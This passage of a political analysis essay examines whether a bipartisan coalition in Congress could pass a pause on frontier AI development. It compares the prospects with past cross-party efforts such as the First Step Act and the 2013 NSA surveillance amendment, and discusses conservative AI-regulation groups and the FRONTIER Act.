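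Blocking a measure once does not settle the matter, either. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Some senators who had united against the ban would probably disagree about whether that was a fair trade.

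### How cross-party coalitions win

James Curry and Frances Lee found that few significant laws pass on party-line votes, and *The Limits of Party* (2020) explains why. They examined what majority parties tried to achieve in each Congress since the mid-1980s. When those parties succeeded, they had usually worked with the minority from the start or dropped the parts of a bill the minority disliked most. This is encouraging for people who want a bipartisan pause, because cooperation is still the normal way to pass a law. But they also found that many priorities failed, and the pause is the part of an AI bill that Republicans would want to drop.

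*Prison Break* (2016), by David Dagan and Steven Teles, shows how a party can come to accept a position it used to reject. After decades of demanding longer sentences, many conservatives turned against mass imprisonment. Falling crime had made the issue less useful in campaigns, and prisons were straining state budgets. But conservatives changed their minds largely because people they already trusted gave them conservative reasons to do so. Pat Nolan, a former Republican leader in the California Assembly who had been to prison for corruption, and his allies described prisons as another expensive government program that didn't work. Evangelicals spoke of redemption. These people acted as validators, whose support assures others on their side that they can hold a position and still belong.

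In 2007, Jerry Madden, a Republican in the Texas House, and John Whitmire, a Democrat in its Senate, persuaded the legislature to spend about $241 million on treatment and supervision instead of building several more prisons. Conservatives elsewhere could then cite the results in Texas, which had a reputation for being tough on crime.

Congress followed with the First Step Act of December 2018. It shortened some mandatory sentences, let many federal prisoners earn earlier release, and extended a 2010 reduction in crack cocaine sentences to people already serving them. The Senate passed it 87 to 12 and the House 358 to 36. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, had not allowed a vote on a broader bill in 2016 and hesitated again in 2018, until Trump publicly asked him to act. After years of preparation and with a Republican president's help, the coalition won a modest reform that applies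 only to federal prisons, which hold roughly one in eight American prisoners.

A coalition can have members in both parties and still lose if leaders oppose it. In July 2013, seven weeks after newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's leaks about government surveillance, Justin Amash, a Republican, and John Conyers, a Democrat, proposed to end the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In the House, 94 Republicans and 111 Democrats voted for their amendment, but it failed by 205 to 217. It would have passed the House if seven opponents had switched. The White House had lobbied against it, and Speaker John Boehner and the Democratic leader, Nancy Pelosi, both voted no.

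Two years later, Congress did end the bulk collection, with large majorities in the House and Senate. The phone companies would keep the records, and officials could still request particular ones. The law that the government used to justify the bulk collection was about to expire, so leaders who blocked reform risked losing other surveillance powers. Pause campaigners have no such deadline. If Congress does nothing about AI, companies can continue training new systems.

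| | Amash–Conyers, 2013 | First Step Act, 2018 | Ban on state AI laws, 2025 | A pause in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validators | In both parties | In both parties | In both parties | Few Republicans in Congress |
| Public attention | High | Moderate by the end | Low | High |
| Leaders | Allowed a vote but opposed the amendment | Allowed a vote after Trump asked | Allowed a vote | Democrats might allow a vote, but Trump is opposed |
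| If Congress does nothing | Collection continues | Sentences stay the same | State laws stay in force | Development continues |
| Result | Failed, 205–217 | Passed | Ban removed, 99–1 | Not yet known |

Three cases cannot prove that these conditions decide the result, but they help explain why people often recommend keeping an issue quiet. In 2021, the writers Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias called the many bipartisan deals that attract little news coverage "Secret Congress." Legislators can compromise on such bills without primary voters hearing of it. Lee had already found that when a president makes an issue a priority, senators divide by party more often, even on issues with little connection to ideology, because a win for the president helps one party and hurts the other.

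But attention does not always prevent a deal. Solender points out that Congress now cooperates across party lines mostly during crises, and gives the 2022 gun law as an example. An accident can make legislators afraid of doing nothing, whereas a campaign speech mainly makes them think about which party will get the credit. An AI disaster might therefore help a coalition despite the attention it would attract.

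### Validators for a pause

Humans First, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, tried to organize the left and right together and gave up after a month. In March 2026, it held a meeting in a New York church hall with Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, and Jeremy Ornstein, who rose to prominence in the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement. During the meeting, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks called the group "a censorship power play", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

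The group then relaunched as an organization of conservatives under Amy Kremer, who helped organize the Trump rally of 6 January 2021. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the joint effort was a great idea in theory but that left and right had different vocabularies and ways of working. Some Trump supporters still thought the group was a front. It grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, which had received early money from a foundation financed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Kremer replied that the group had become independent before she joined and had taken no money from him.

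Dagan and Teles's account suggests why this accusation matters. Nolan could persuade conservatives because they did not suspect him of selling them a liberal idea. A conservative recruited and paid by an AI safety group would be much less convincing, even if her views were sincere. Campaigners who want Republicans to vouch for their cause may have to let them raise their own money and choose their own demands.

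Kremer's demands after the split were surprisingly strong. In May, more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed her group's letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. This resembles the approval that the Sanders–Casar bill would require once its halt ended, though it is not itself a halt. Sanders and Bannon appeared together at the September assembly but did not agree on a remedy. Separate organizations may therefore do more for a pause than joint events, as long as someone in Congress can combine their demands into one bill.

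Few Republicans there are trying to do so. According to Lau and colleagues, a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus had more than two dozen House members in November, and its chairs were two Democrats and one Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Its members want to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, and most would probably consider a halt incompatible with that aim. Even if they all supported a halt, they would be fewer than the 30 House Republicans that a united Democratic Party would need to override a veto.

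Republican leaders have also been unwilling to hold votes. Speaker Mike Johnson sent the House home in September without acting on AI safety. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, who had a bill to require a kill switch, told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably in the session after them (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, which removes this obstacle. But they cannot give reluctant Republicans permission to vote for a pause, as Trump did for the First Step Act.

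### Whether defeat will change Republican minds

Supporters of a coalition can reply that the midterms gave Republicans a new reason to join. The party lost both chambers in a year when its president dismissed public worry about AI. A Republican running in 2028 could use a bipartisan AI bill to show independence from him. Senators Ted Budd of North Carolina and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, for example, hold seats in competitive states that are up that year. If every Democrat supported an ordinary bill, it would need only four Republican votes to reach 60.

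The same defeats also removed many of the Republicans with the most to gain from compromise, those in close districts. Most of the survivors represent safer seats, where a primary is a greater danger than the general election. The defeats give them a reason to say something about AI, especially about data centers, but they could do so at less risk by supporting testing, liability or child safety bills than by supporting a halt. The incentive to act is strongest for a handful of senators and for these milder bills.

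### When one party campaigns on the issue

The FRONTIER Act will be an early test of whether a coalition can last once one party has something to gain from the issue. Lau and colleagues report that after the election, Lori Trahan began rewriting the bill and considered advancing it without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not yet agreed to the changes. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Pause campaigners would probably prefer her version, and Democrats could pass it in the House without Republican votes. But it would need Republican votes in the Senate, which Obernolte's support might have helped win.

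Earlier coalitions have survived much campaigning on their issues. Democrats had run on gun control for years before 15 Republican senators voted for the 2022 gun law. Ron DeSantis, a Republican, promised during his 2023 presidential campaign to repeal the First Step Act, a criminal justice law. The act is still in force, although the coalition behind it has not passed anything as large since. In both cases, legislators could argue about the issue in public and still agree on a limited bill because the negotiators left out the demands that most divided the parties.

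A coalition for testing, audits and shutdown switches could probably survive a Democratic campaign on AI in the same way. A coalition for a pause would have a harder time, because negotiators would leave out the halt. That coalition might last if Republicans had their own version before 2028 and defended it as protection against China and the technology companies, and if Democratic leaders shared the credit with them. If Democratic candidates spend the next two years promising a halt that Trump condemns, Republicans who might have supported one will have to vote for their opponents' campaign promise to get it.
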